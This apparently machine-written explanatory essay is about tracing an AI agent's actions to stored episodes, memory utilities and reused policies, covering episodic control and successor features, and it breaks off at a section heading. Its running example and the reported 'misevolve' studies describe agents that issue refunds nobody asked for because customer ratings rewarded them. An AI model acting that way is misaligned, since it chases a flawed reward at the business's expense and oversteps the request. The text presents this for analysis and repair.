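# Tracing an AI agent's actions to its stored experiences and reused skills

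## How an agent can learn without changing its weights

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal in steps. It takes in a message or the output of a tool, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. In many recent agents, a large language model chooses the actions. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which text it produces for a given input. These weights usually stay fixed once the agent is in service. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem point out in *Learning on the Job* (2026) that updating them costs money, can damage abilities the model already had, and requires a new safety evaluation each time. But an agent with only fixed weights would have to solve a problem from scratch every time it came up.

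An agent with fixed weights commonly learns through a memory store, an external collection of text, code and numbers that it reads and writes. Much of the store consists of episodes, which are records of single past tasks that describe the situation, what the agent did, and how it turned out. The store may also contain general notes and skills, which are reusable procedures written as text or code. Many systems give each item a number, called its stored utility and written Q, to express how valuable it has been. Retrieval is the selection of stored items for the current decision, usually because they resemble it.

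An agent built this way can behave differently in June than it did in May even though nobody has changed the model. Anyone explaining a particular action has to examine the store as well as the model and work out which item was responsible, which is called the attribution problem. That item may have been scored wrongly, in which case the agent learned the wrong lesson even though it followed the score correctly.

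### The loop

*Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that keeps its skills in editable files, divides the cycle into five steps: observe, read, act, feedback, write. For example, suppose a customer asks an online shop's customer-service agent where a late parcel is. The agent receives the message and searches its store for similar cases. The search returns several past episodes in which the agent gave an unhappy customer a refund and earned a high score. With those episodes in its prompt, the model issues a refund the customer never asked for. The customer leaves a top rating, and the agent stores the conversation as another successful refund.

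The example, up to the refund, comes from *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses it to illustrate a method that scores each part of an agent's history by how much it raises the likelihood of the action. The example was not one of the paper's eight test cases.

Two equations describe the loop. In the notation of Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, they are:

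$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U\big(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t\big)$$

The first gives the action and the second gives the new contents of the store. The symbols mean:

- $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$, here the customer's message.
- $M_t$ is the whole memory store at that moment, and $R(M_t, x_t)$ is the part of it that retrieval selects for this message.
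- $g_t$ is the current goal, such as resolving the customer's enquiry.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the rule that turns all this into an action. For a language-model agent it is the model plus its prompt, and $\theta$ stands for the weights.
- $a_t$ is the action: the refund.
- $o_t$ is the result that comes back from the environment, for instance the payment system's confirmation.
- $r_t$ is the reward, a number that rates how well things went. Here it is the customer's rating.
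- $U$ is the update rule that writes to the store.

The weights $\theta$ have no time index, and nothing in the second equation changes them, so what the agent has learned since deployment can affect its actions only through $R(M_t, x_t)$. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own version of the formula. This makes tracing easier because there is only one channel to monitor.

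Problems start with the update, $U$. Du stresses that a well-designed update summarises, removes duplicates, ranks by priority, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes, rather than just adding a line to a file. The two equations also affect each other, because the agent's actions determine what goes into the store and the store shapes later actions. A single bad write can therefore affect many later steps.

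How can a policy change when the model inside it does not? *Memento* (2025) defines an agent whose model stays fixed while a separate retrieval rule learns which past cases to show it. *Memento-Skills* writes the resulting policy as a weighted average:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $c$ is one stored case, $\mu$ is the probability of retrieving that case, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the probability that the fixed model takes action $a$ after reading it. In an invented example, the store has two relevant episodes, a past refund and a past tracking lookup. The model issues a refund with probability 0.7 after reading the refund episode and 0.1 after reading the lookup episode. If retrieval picks each episode half the time, the chance of a refund is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. If a few high ratings then raise the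 refund episode's stored utility, and retrieval begins to pick it nine times in ten, the chance of a refund rises to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64, even though the model still responds to each episode with the same probabilities.

There is reasonable evidence that loops of this kind improve performance. Tablan and colleagues tested one on simulated bank customer service, with 97 tasks and four attempts at each. A task counted as solved if the bank's database ended in the correct state. Their comparison agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept no memory between attempts. With Mistral Large as the model, adding a memory that received only a success-or-failure result for each attempt raised the success rate to 1.6 times the comparison agent's. When the memory also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the success rate was 2.6 times the comparison agent's. With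 Claude Sonnet 5, the same corrections raised the success rate from 0.248 to 0.397.

Those gains should be discounted somewhat, because the authors work for the company that makes the memory system and the feedback was free of error. The agent also met the same 97 tasks repeatedly, so the gains partly measure recall of solutions to identical problems. *Memento-Skills* reports gains of 13.7 and 20.8 percentage points over a version with a static library, on two benchmarks of difficult questions.

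### What the weights hold and what the store holds

An agent's weights hold what it learned in training, including language, general knowledge, and habits such as a tendency to placate annoyed customers, while a separate store holds what has happened to the agent since. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) likewise defines agent memory as an external repository alongside the frozen knowledge in the weights, and distinguishes the whole repository from the part the model receives at a given step.

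An external store helps with tracing because it consists of separate entries. An engineer can list them, read them, correct one, restore its previous version or delete it, then run the agent again. By contrast, training on an episode makes small changes to a vast number of weights, each of which also serves other purposes, so the episode is not stored in any one place. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that experience spread across weights is much harder to trace to its source, give an expiry date or delete than experience in an external store.

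The experiment by Tablan and colleagues includes a neat check that the learning really does sit outside the model. They froze the store that each model had built and gave it to the other. Mistral Large gained 0.224 in success rate from the store built with Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet gained 0.066 from Mistral's. Knowledge that moves between two models as a set of files cannot be in the weights of either. The unequal gains carry a warning too, since what an entry does depends partly on the model that reads it. (The two stores also differed in content, so the comparison does not isolate the reader.)

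Editing stored entries one at a time can leave errors behind. Du gives the example of an agent that handles returns and stores each request as an episode. After several hundred episodes, the agent may condense the pattern into a rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement. It may also have a script for processing the return. The episode, the rule and the script are separate entries, so deleting a faulty episode leaves the rule in place, along with any error the rule took from it. Summaries can also overwrite the records they came from, leaving no original to inspect.

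An item's stored utility records how tasks turned out when the item was in use, but it is easily mistaken for a fact about the item itself. In *Memento-Skills*, each skill's utility starts at 0.5 and then becomes its successes divided by its successes plus failures. This ratio doesn't show whether the skill caused those results. Jiang and colleagues describe a class of systems that choose what to keep and retrieve partly by learned utility, so a wrong score changes what the model gets to read. One such system, MemRL, attaches Q-values to past experiences and revises them as results come in.

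### One refund, four questions

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) produced behaviour very like the unrequested refund. They wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned, then a new request for which the historically popular action was wrong. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful action in more than 60% of cases. Without the history in the prompt, none of the seven models did so. This is strong evidence that the histories caused the behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how often a working agent would accumulate such a history, because the researchers wrote these by hand.

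Shao and colleagues also let a service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, testing it every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. They attribute the collapse to that episode. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but rerunning the simulation without the episode would test it more directly.

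"The memory caused the refund" turns out to be a loose claim, which runs together four questions with different answers and different evidence:

1. Did the agent retrieve the memory?
2. Did the memory change the action?
3. Did the change improve the outcome?
4. Was the memory's stored score right?

Retrieval is the easiest to establish, because it can be checked in a log of the model's input. The log has to show the text as the model received it, since a long entry may have been cut short. Without such a log, a wrong answer is hard to diagnose. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) notes that one cannot tell from final accuracy whether the fault lies in what the agent stored, how it searched, or how the model used the result. On 1,540 questions about long conversations, changing the search method moved accuracy by about 20 points, while changing how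 the system wrote its memories moved it by 3 to 8.

Still, an agent may not use a memory that is in its prompt. In one set of tool-using tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the correct, current value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) found the same problem in 8,000 recorded attempts at software-repair tasks with three memory systems. Most of the entries delivered to the agent were irrelevant, and between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones went unused, depending on the system.

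The opposite mistake is to conclude that a refund in the memory caused a refund in the action just because both appear. The model might have issued the refund anyway. Whether the memory changed the action depends on the counterfactual, meaning what the model would have done if the past refunds had been missing from the prompt and everything else had been the same. Because language models usually choose with some randomness, the memory's effect is normally a shift in probability, such as the rise from 0.40 to 0.64 in the invented example.

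A memory that changes an agent's action may help or hurt, and a single result is poor evidence of which. The appropriate measure is expected return, the total reward that follows a choice, averaged over all the ways events might unfold. It is written $\mathbb{E}[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots]$, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A memory improves the outcome if expected return is higher with it than without it. Xu and colleagues report many single results that went against the memory's judged effect. The agent failed in 23.2% of the attempts where it made beneficial use of a memory, and succeeded in 5 of the 16 where its use was harmful. Sixteen is a small number, and a language model assigned the labels "beneficial" and "harmful" by reading the recorded run, with no rerun to compare. Every memory configuration had a success rate within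 0.4 percentage points of that of an agent with no memory, so comparing overall success rates would have missed nearly all of these helpful and harmful uses.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* arranges similar checks as a series of gates. The record must remain in the store, and the agent must retrieve it, use it, and perform better because of it. The stored score needs a separate check, because a memory can pass every gate when the reward was wrong. This happens in the parcel case if the only reward is the customer's rating. The agent retrieved the past refunds, they changed its action, and the rating went up, so the memory worked by the agent's own measure. But the shop lost money, and the customer still does not know where the parcel is.

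A score can be wrong in two ways that need different repairs. A misspecified reward is a stored score that measured the wrong thing, or measured it wrongly, from the start. The customer's rating is an example if it reflects pleasure at getting free money when the shop wanted to know whether the refund was due. A stale memory is an item that was right when the agent wrote it but has since become wrong. Suppose the past refunds date from a postal strike, when the shop told its agents to refund every late parcel. Those refunds were correct and deserved their high scores, but the strike is now over. Luo and colleagues observe that outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign, since it can remain just as relevant in meaning to the new request. A similarity search will therefore keep finding it.

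The store may hold the same list of high-scoring refunds in both cases. Removing the old episodes may be enough if the strike explains them, but it helps only briefly if the rating is at fault, because the next refund will earn the same high score and be stored too.

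## Agents that compute action values directly from stored episodes

Some reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from numerical rewards by trial and error, choose actions directly from stored episodes. They look up how well each available action turned out in similar situations, average the results, and take the action with the highest average. Researchers call this episodic control. Anyone with access to the stored episodes can repeat the arithmetic, so it is often possible to tell exactly whether a memory changed the action. This is harder with a language model that reads about past refunds and then issues one, because the hardest part to explain happens inside the model.

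### From stored returns to an action

The simplest version comes from Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*. Its store is a table with an entry for each combination of state $s$ (the agent's description of its situation) and action $a$ that the agent has tried. The entry holds a return, the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. The agent proceeds as follows:

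1. It converts what it observes, such as a video-game screen, into a vector, a list of numbers that lets it measure how far apart two situations are.
2. For each action, it finds the $k$ nearest stored states in which it took that action.
3. It averages their returns to get an estimate for the action.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except on about one step in 200, when it picks at random.
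5. After the episode, it works backwards through the steps and writes the return that followed each one into the table.

The estimate in step 3 is:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Q(s^{(i)},a)$$

Here $s^{(1)}$ to $s^{(k)}$ are the nearest states. If the table already has an entry for exactly this state and action, the agent uses that value alone and ignores the neighbours. In step 5 a new pair simply receives the return $R_t$, while an existing entry keeps the highest return seen so far:

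$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \max\{Q(s_t,a_t),\ R_t\}$$

This makes the agent quick to repeat a success. In a three-dimensional game about collecting apples and avoiding lemons, it needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a level of performance that A3C, a standard neural-network method, took over 40 million steps to match. But neural-network methods eventually overtook it on two of the five Atari games that Blundell and colleagues tried.

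Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, gave nearer episodes more weight:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\kappa(h,h_i)}{\sum_j \kappa(h,h_j)}, \qquad \kappa(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2+\delta}$$

The vector $h$ represents the current situation and $h_i$ a stored one. The similarity $\kappa$ shrinks as the distance between them grows, and the small constant $\delta$ (0.001) stops it from becoming infinite when they coincide. The sum runs over the 50 nearest entries for the action. When the agent returns to a stored situation, it moves the value part of the way towards a new estimate:

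$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,\big(Q^{(N)} - Q_i\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the stored value moves, up or down. The target $Q^{(N)}$ adds the rewards from the next 100 steps to the table's estimate of the rewards after that.

Across 57 Atari games, this agent's median score after 10 million frames was 54.6% of human level. The 2016 method reached 45.4%, and a strong neural-network method called Prioritised Replay reached 22.4%. By 40 million frames, Prioritised Replay had moved ahead, scoring 89.0% to this agent's 83.3%.

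### Reading off each episode's share

Both estimates are weighted sums, with every weight equal to $1/k$ in the plain average. An entry with weight $w_i$ and value $Q_i$ contributes $w_i Q_i$ to the total, and a log of the lookup is enough to list every contribution.

Suppose the shop's customer-service agent worked this way and had to choose between issuing a refund and answering the question about the parcel. If the three nearest refund episodes had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and returns of 10, 8 and 0, the value of a refund would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.4. If the same calculation over past answers gave 7.0, the agent would issue the refund.

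Without the first episode, the other two weights rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, and the refund is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8. The agent now answers the question. Repeating the calculation for each episode gives:

| Refund episode | Weight | Return | Contribution | Refund value without it | Action without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 4.80 | Answer |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 | 7.14 | Refund |
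| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0 | 9.25 | Refund |

An episode's contribution can be a poor guide to what would happen without it. B supplies about a third of the total, but removing it barely changes the value. C supplies nothing, yet it lowers the estimate by 1.85 because it takes up a fifth of the weight. The effect of an episode's presence is:

$$\hat{Q} - \hat{Q}_{-i} = \frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,\big(Q_i - \hat{Q}\big)$$

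where $\hat{Q}_{-i}$ is the estimate without episode $i$. An episode matters most when it has a large weight and a return far from the average.

In practice, the next-nearest refund episode would take the free place. If that episode were as close as C and had a return of 9, the refund's value would be 6.0 and the agent would still answer. The agent would choose the refund again only if the episode's return were above 12.5. A store with many similar high-scoring refunds is harder to interpret, because removing any one of them may change almost nothing even though together they determine the action.

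The lookup returns table entries, each covering one step of an episode. Several entries from the same episode may be among the neighbours, so their contributions need to be added together. If there is an exact match, that single entry gets all the weight. Blundell and colleagues found exact matches for about 10% of state-action pairs in some Atari games and 60% in another, but for fewer than 0.1% in their three-dimensional mazes. The log also has to mark the steps on which the agent chose at random, because those choices didn't depend on any memory.

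### Choosing examples to account for a decision

Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023) made traceability the aim in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, whereas it had been a by-product of episodic control. Their accountable offline controller learns from a fixed collection of past decisions, such as hospital records, and supports each new decision with particular examples from that collection. They argue that looking up the nearest records is not enough, because distances between raw histories mean little and a case halfway between two others need not have an outcome halfway between theirs.

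Their answer is to train a neural network to predict the outcome from the current observation, the history and a proposed action. They then measure similarity in the network's last layer before the output. The step from that layer to the prediction is linear, so a mixture of examples in the layer gives the same mixture of outcomes:

$$b_t = \sum_c w^c\, b^c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat{v}_t = \sum_c w^c\, v^c$$

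Here $b_t$ is the layer's vector for the new case, $b^c$ is the vector for example $c$, and $v^c$ is that example's recorded outcome. The match is only as good as the network's fit to those outcomes. The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the examples must surround the new case. The controller looks for the tightest surrounding group of at most one more example than the layer has dimensions, which makes the weights unique.

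If no group surrounds the case, the controller uses the closest point it can reach. The remaining distance, called the residual, shows how far the decision goes beyond recorded experience and sets an upper limit on the error in the estimated value. At each step the controller samples 100 possible actions, typically discards the half with the largest residuals, and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated value.

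Sun and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum. Half of the data came from a version with reversed controls, so the controller had to find examples from the right system. With 100,000 recorded steps, it scored −1.39, where higher is better. Two nearest-neighbour controllers scored −557 and −849, and a black-box planning method scored −1.5. The controller needed to discard poorly supported actions. When it kept every candidate action in a test with more data, its score fell from −1.25 to −853.

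A maze experiment tested the explanations more directly. The data came from four experts, none of whom had travelled the controller's whole route. The selected examples showed that journeys from one pair of experts supported the early steps and journeys from the other pair supported the later ones. The researchers then changed how often one expert's journeys appeared in the data. The controller went through the gate that this expert used in 42 of 100 runs with the original data, 76 with four copies of the expert's journeys, and 17 with only a quarter of them. The success rate hardly changed. This is better evidence than the list of examples alone, because it shows that changing the examples changes the behaviour in the expected direction.

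They also adapted the method to imitate clinicians' decisions about oxygen therapy, using records of more than 6,000 hospital patients. It agreed with the clinicians about as often as a neural network did. For some unusual patients, the supporting examples included both treatments, which could alert a doctor to a doubtful case. Looking only at such a patient's nearest neighbours might give no warning, because they may all have received the same treatment. The test measured only agreement with past decisions, so it doesn't show whether following the method would have improved patients' outcomes.

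The explanations slow the controller down. An exact search for the tightest group of examples takes too long, so the controller searches only among the nearest ones, and even then a step can take close to ten seconds. The controller also needed enough examples to perform well in the pendulum test, where it scored −510 when limited to 10 and −1.25 with 20.

### Using the table to rank a language model's proposals

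Yan, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models*, carried the stored-value table over to language-model agents. Each entry describes a situation and an action in words, and holds a vector for the pair and the highest return seen. A language model proposes 5 or 10 actions for the current situation. The agent then estimates the value of each from the 20 nearest entries, using the same inverse-distance weights as neural episodic control, and chooses between them with probabilities:

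$$P(a) = \frac{\exp\big(\hat{Q}(s,a)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\hat{Q}(s,a')/\tau\big)}$$

A smaller $\tau$ makes the agent favour the highest value more strongly. If the refund and the answer were the only two proposals and $\tau$ were 1, the probability of a refund would be 0.60 with episode A in the store and 0.10 without it.

The language model does not read the memories in this design, so there is no need to work out how it interpreted them. But it does propose the actions that the agent considers. The table can show why the agent chose a refund over an answer, but not why the model proposed a refund, which depends on the model's weights. Because each vector covers the situation and action together, an episode can also support an action that the agent did not take in it. For example, a past offer of store credit might raise the estimate for a refund. The 2016 method avoids this by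 keeping a separate list for each action.

Yan and colleagues tested the table without the language model's proposals on Overcooked, a cooking game presented as text. The table learned faster than DQN, a standard method that stores values in a neural network. In one version of the game, it did so even though it could hold only 100 of about 1,000 possible situation-action pairs. It failed on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that can offer 50 actions at a time, until the language model narrowed the choice.

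The strongest version also trained the language model on the stored experiences, so the weights did not stay fixed. Results on one class of ALFWorld tasks give some idea of what each part contributed. The success rates below are for five proposals per step where the table ranks them:

| Agent | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Original model, ranked by the table | 0.65 | 0.22 |
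| Trained model alone | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Trained model, ranked by the table | 0.95 | 0.81 |

With the original model, the table helped greatly on familiar tasks and hardly at all on new ones. Much of the improvement on new tasks came from training the model, and the table's arithmetic cannot trace that part to individual episodes. (With 15 proposals, the original model and the table reached 0.35 on new tasks, so the number of proposals matters too.)

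### When training changes the similarity measure

A list of contributions doesn't explain why the agent treated two situations as similar. In the main Atari version of the 2016 method, a fixed random projection turns each screen into a vector, so an engineer can reproduce the distances at any time. In neural episodic control, a neural network produces the vectors, and training by gradient descent keeps changing both the network and the stored vectors and values. Repeating a lookup later may therefore give different neighbours and weights, so the log has to record the ones the agent used.

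The stored values in neural episodic control are also harder to trace to events, because each includes the table's estimate of the reward after the first 100 steps. If an entry has a value of 10, part of that may come from other entries, and finding out how much requires a history of the updates.

Sun and colleagues class episodic control as unaccountable, but that label seems too strong for the 2016 version, which uses a fixed projection. Their own controller uses a trained network to identify similar cases. They also suggest replacing the recorded return with a learned value on more complex tasks. The explanation would then depend on a network's predictions about the examples.

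But a fixed measure can miss details that matter. Pritzel and colleagues point out that random projections of a screen cannot focus on the few pixels that may decide an action's value, and their trained measure gave better average results. This may be less of a problem with text. Yan and colleagues took their vectors from BERT, an older language model, and found that training it further made little difference in the one comparison they report. Where that holds, keeping the measure fixed makes tracing easier with little loss in performance.

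### When a stored value can only rise

A more serious fault of keeping only the highest return, which Blundell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the rule is unsuitable when the same action can have different results. *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. One action always earns 10. Another earns 20 half the time and loses 10 the other half, so its average is 5. Once the second action has earned 20, the table lists it at 20 and the first at 10, so the agent keeps choosing the second however often it loses. In the paper's tests on a windy grid and several simplified Atari games, episodic control learned quickly but then generally settled on inferior solutions.

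Blundell and colleagues report that the obvious fix, storing the latest return instead of the highest, did worse in preliminary experiments. The more recent *Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) adds a memory for bad results. The agent stores the steps that led up to a simulated robot's falls and collisions, then favours actions unlike them. A trained network also estimates the risk of each action, so the stored failures only partly explain which action the agent chooses.

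Keeping the maximum also prevents the agent from learning that a reward has fallen. Suppose refunds used to earn 10, but the shop changes its policy so that they earn 2. When the agent next issues a refund in exactly the same situation, the rule keeps the 10. It would do the same if the original 10 had been a mistake. An averaging update, like the one in neural episodic control, would begin to lower the value.

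The damage is smaller when situations rarely repeat exactly. A refund in a slightly different situation gets its own entry with a value of 2, which lowers the average for similar cases. But the old entry stays at 10, and the agent still uses only that entry when a situation matches it exactly. The agent discards the least recently used entry when the table is full, but this entry stays in use as long as it keeps leading the agent to issue refunds.

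## Finding which reused policy supplied an action

A reinforcement-learning agent can also store the policy it learns for each task in a library of source policies and reuse these policies on new tasks. Tracing an action then requires finding which source policy it came from. The same problem arises with language-model agents that reuse skills written as text or code, but source policies have numerical predictions attached, so much of the tracing can again be done by arithmetic.

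### Taking the highest value in the library

The standard method is generalized policy improvement, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, designed for tasks that share an environment and differ only in their rewards. At each decision, the agent does the following:

1. For every available action $a$ and every source policy $\pi_i$, it estimates the total reward on the current task if it takes that action once and follows that policy from then on.
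2. It finds the highest of all these estimates.
3. It takes the action that the highest estimate belongs to.

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The highest estimate belongs to one action and one policy, so a log of the estimates identifies both. The policy with the highest estimate can change from step to step. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that commutes to an office and values coffee, food and a short journey. It knows three routes: one through café A, one through café B, and a long one through a park to café A and then café B. At home, the café A route has the highest value, so the agent sets off on it. At café A it compares the routes again, and now the rest of the long route has the highest value, so it goes on to café B before the office. This journey matches none of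 the three stored routes, but the log still links each leg to one of them. Without the long route in its library, the agent would not have gone from café A to café B.

If the estimates are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as the best source policy, whatever situation the agent starts from. If they are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens to:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\geq\; \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

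The worst-case shortfall depends heavily on the discount $\gamma$. An error of 0.1 allows a shortfall of up to 2 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and up to 20 when it is 0.99. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, add that the guarantee means little if the library is weak, since matching the best of several poor policies may not be useful.

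### Storing behaviour and reward separately

The method would be slow if the agent had to relearn the value of every source policy for each new task. Barreto and colleagues avoid this by describing each step with a list of features $\phi$, which are numbers for things that might matter, and writing the reward as a weighted sum of them, $r = \phi \cdot \mathbf{w}$. For each source policy, the agent learns successor features:

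$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi_t + \gamma\phi_{t+1} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+2} + \dots \,\big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big]$$

These are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The value of the action is the same weighted sum, applied to the totals:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

Suppose the shop's agent keeps track of two features, customer satisfaction and money refunded, and has two source policies. When a customer asks about a late parcel, it can issue a refund or inform the customer where the parcel is. The table uses invented totals:

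| Source policy and action | $\psi$ (satisfied, refunded) | Value with $\mathbf{w}$ = (1, 0) | Value with $\mathbf{w}$ = (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, refund | (5, 4) | 5 | 3 |
| Policy 1, inform | (3, 1) | 3 | 2.5 |
| Policy 2, refund | (3, 3) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Policy 2, inform | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |

The weights (1, 0) correspond to the customer's rating, which counts satisfaction and ignores the cost. With these weights, policy 1 supplies a refund. If the shop corrects the reward by putting a weight of −0.5 on refunds, policy 2 supplies information. The source policies and their totals are the same in both cases. The action changes because the new weight takes 2 points off policy 1's refund and nothing off policy 2's answer, as the table shows.

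Episodic control has no such shortcut, because correcting a wrong reward may mean recalculating every stored return that includes it. With successor features, Barreto and colleagues point out, only the part that has changed needs relearning. The learning rules in *Noise Resilience of Successor and Predecessor Feature Algorithms* make the separation explicit. One rule moves $\mathbf{w}$ towards weights that predict the observed reward:

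$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\,\big(R_t - \phi\cdot\mathbf{w}\big)\,\phi$$

The rule for $\psi$ uses observed features, not rewards, so a wrong rating cannot directly change the totals. It can still have an indirect effect, because past rewards determined which policies the agent learned. If a shop had always overrated refunds, its library might be full of policies that issue them.

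Experiments provide good evidence that changing the weights can change behaviour immediately. Barreto, Hou and colleagues trained an agent to collect coffee in a small grid world and, separately, to collect food. They then gave it weights that favoured coffee and penalised food. It performed reasonably well straight away, though they had not trained it to avoid anything. An ordinary learning agent started far behind but eventually overtook it.

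Barreto, Dabney and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the agent had to work out the weights from the rewards it received. It moved through four rooms, collecting some objects and avoiding others. The value of each type of object changed with each new task, every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks. The agent's average return was more than double that of another method for reusing old policies, which itself did about twice as well as learning without reuse.

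### What new weights cannot repair

The correction in the table works only because the agent was already tracking refunds. If satisfaction had been its only feature, no choice of $\mathbf{w}$ could have penalised refunds. In the commuting example, the agent can record each café's food quality for later use, even when it isn't hungry. An engineer could likewise add features for bad outcomes that the current reward leaves out.

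If the agent estimates $\mathbf{w}$ from the customers' ratings, it will get (1, 0) again, however much data it collects. To correct the weights, the shop has to set the weight on refunds itself or supply rewards that include their cost.

A more awkward problem is that the reward has to be linear in the features. Suppose the shop objects only to refunds that were not due. A single weight on money refunded penalises justified and unjustified refunds equally. The engineer could add a feature for unjustified refunds, but the agent would then have to learn new totals for it under every source policy. (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues note that any reward fits the formula if it is itself one of the features. That is true, but it doesn't help with a reward that nobody thought of in advance.)

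Even the right weights only rank the behaviours that the library makes available. A second theorem in the 2016 paper limits how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible one:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\leq\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here $Q^{*}$ is the value under the best policy for the current weights $\mathbf{w}$, $\mathbf{w}_j$ are the weights of a task the agent has already solved, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the size of the largest feature vector. If the nearest solved task used the weights (1, 0), the shop's corrected weights of (1, −0.5) are 0.5 away. A bigger correction would weaken the guarantee further, and the agent might need to learn a new policy.

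The totals in $\psi$ can also go out of date. If the courier's tracking service stops working, telling customers where to look for their parcels will no longer satisfy them, but policy 2's entry for informing will remain (4, 0) until the agent relearns it. Changing $\mathbf{w}$ doesn't fix this stale memory. An engineer can't simply correct the step that changed either, because representations of this kind replace individual transitions with accumulated totals (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive representations*). The totals make decisions fast, but they are reliable only while the environment keeps working the same way.

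### When the winning policy is a poor explanation

A small change in a weight can change which policy the log names. With a weight of −0.25 on refunds, policy 1's refund and policy 2's answer are both worth exactly 4. At −0.24 the refund is worth 4.04, so policy 1 supplies the action, but at −0.26 it is worth 3.96 and policy 2 does. The log should therefore record the runner-up and the margin as well as the winner. If each estimate could be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, a lead of less than $2\epsilon$ does not establish which policy should have won.

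Two policies can also have nearly the same value for the same action. Suppose the library has a third policy whose totals for informing are (4.2, 0.5), which makes the action worth 3.95 with the corrected weights. The log still lists policy 2, but the agent would inform the customer even without it. If policy 3 were not there, removing policy 2 would make the agent choose the refund again, because the refund is worth 3 and informing would be worth only 2.5. As with stored episodes, an engineer can check this by removing each policy in turn and repeating the calculation.

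The policy credited with supplying an action may not have chosen that action itself, because its estimate assumes only that it takes over afterwards. Alver and Precup point out that the selected action may differ from what every source policy would have done in that situation. The log then shows which policy's later behaviour made the action look best. It would be sensible to record the winning policy's own choice as well, so that a reader can see whether it matches the selected action.

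The agent may never carry out that later behaviour either, because it compares all the policies again at the next step. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as pessimistic because it acts on a lower bound. If the estimates are exact, the agent should expect to earn at least 4 on average from informing, and it may earn more by switching policies later.

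The winning policy's name is more informative when the library is carefully designed. Alver and Precup train each policy to collect one feature and leave the others alone. When that is possible, each policy's totals are zero for every feature except its own, so the winner's name also shows which feature attracted the agent. They prove that one such policy per feature is enough to earn the maximum undiscounted reward for any weights, but the proof assumes that the environment has no randomness and that the agent can obtain each feature separately. Satisfaction and refunds probably can't be obtained separately, because a refund tends to increase both.

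### Blending behaviours with the option keyboard

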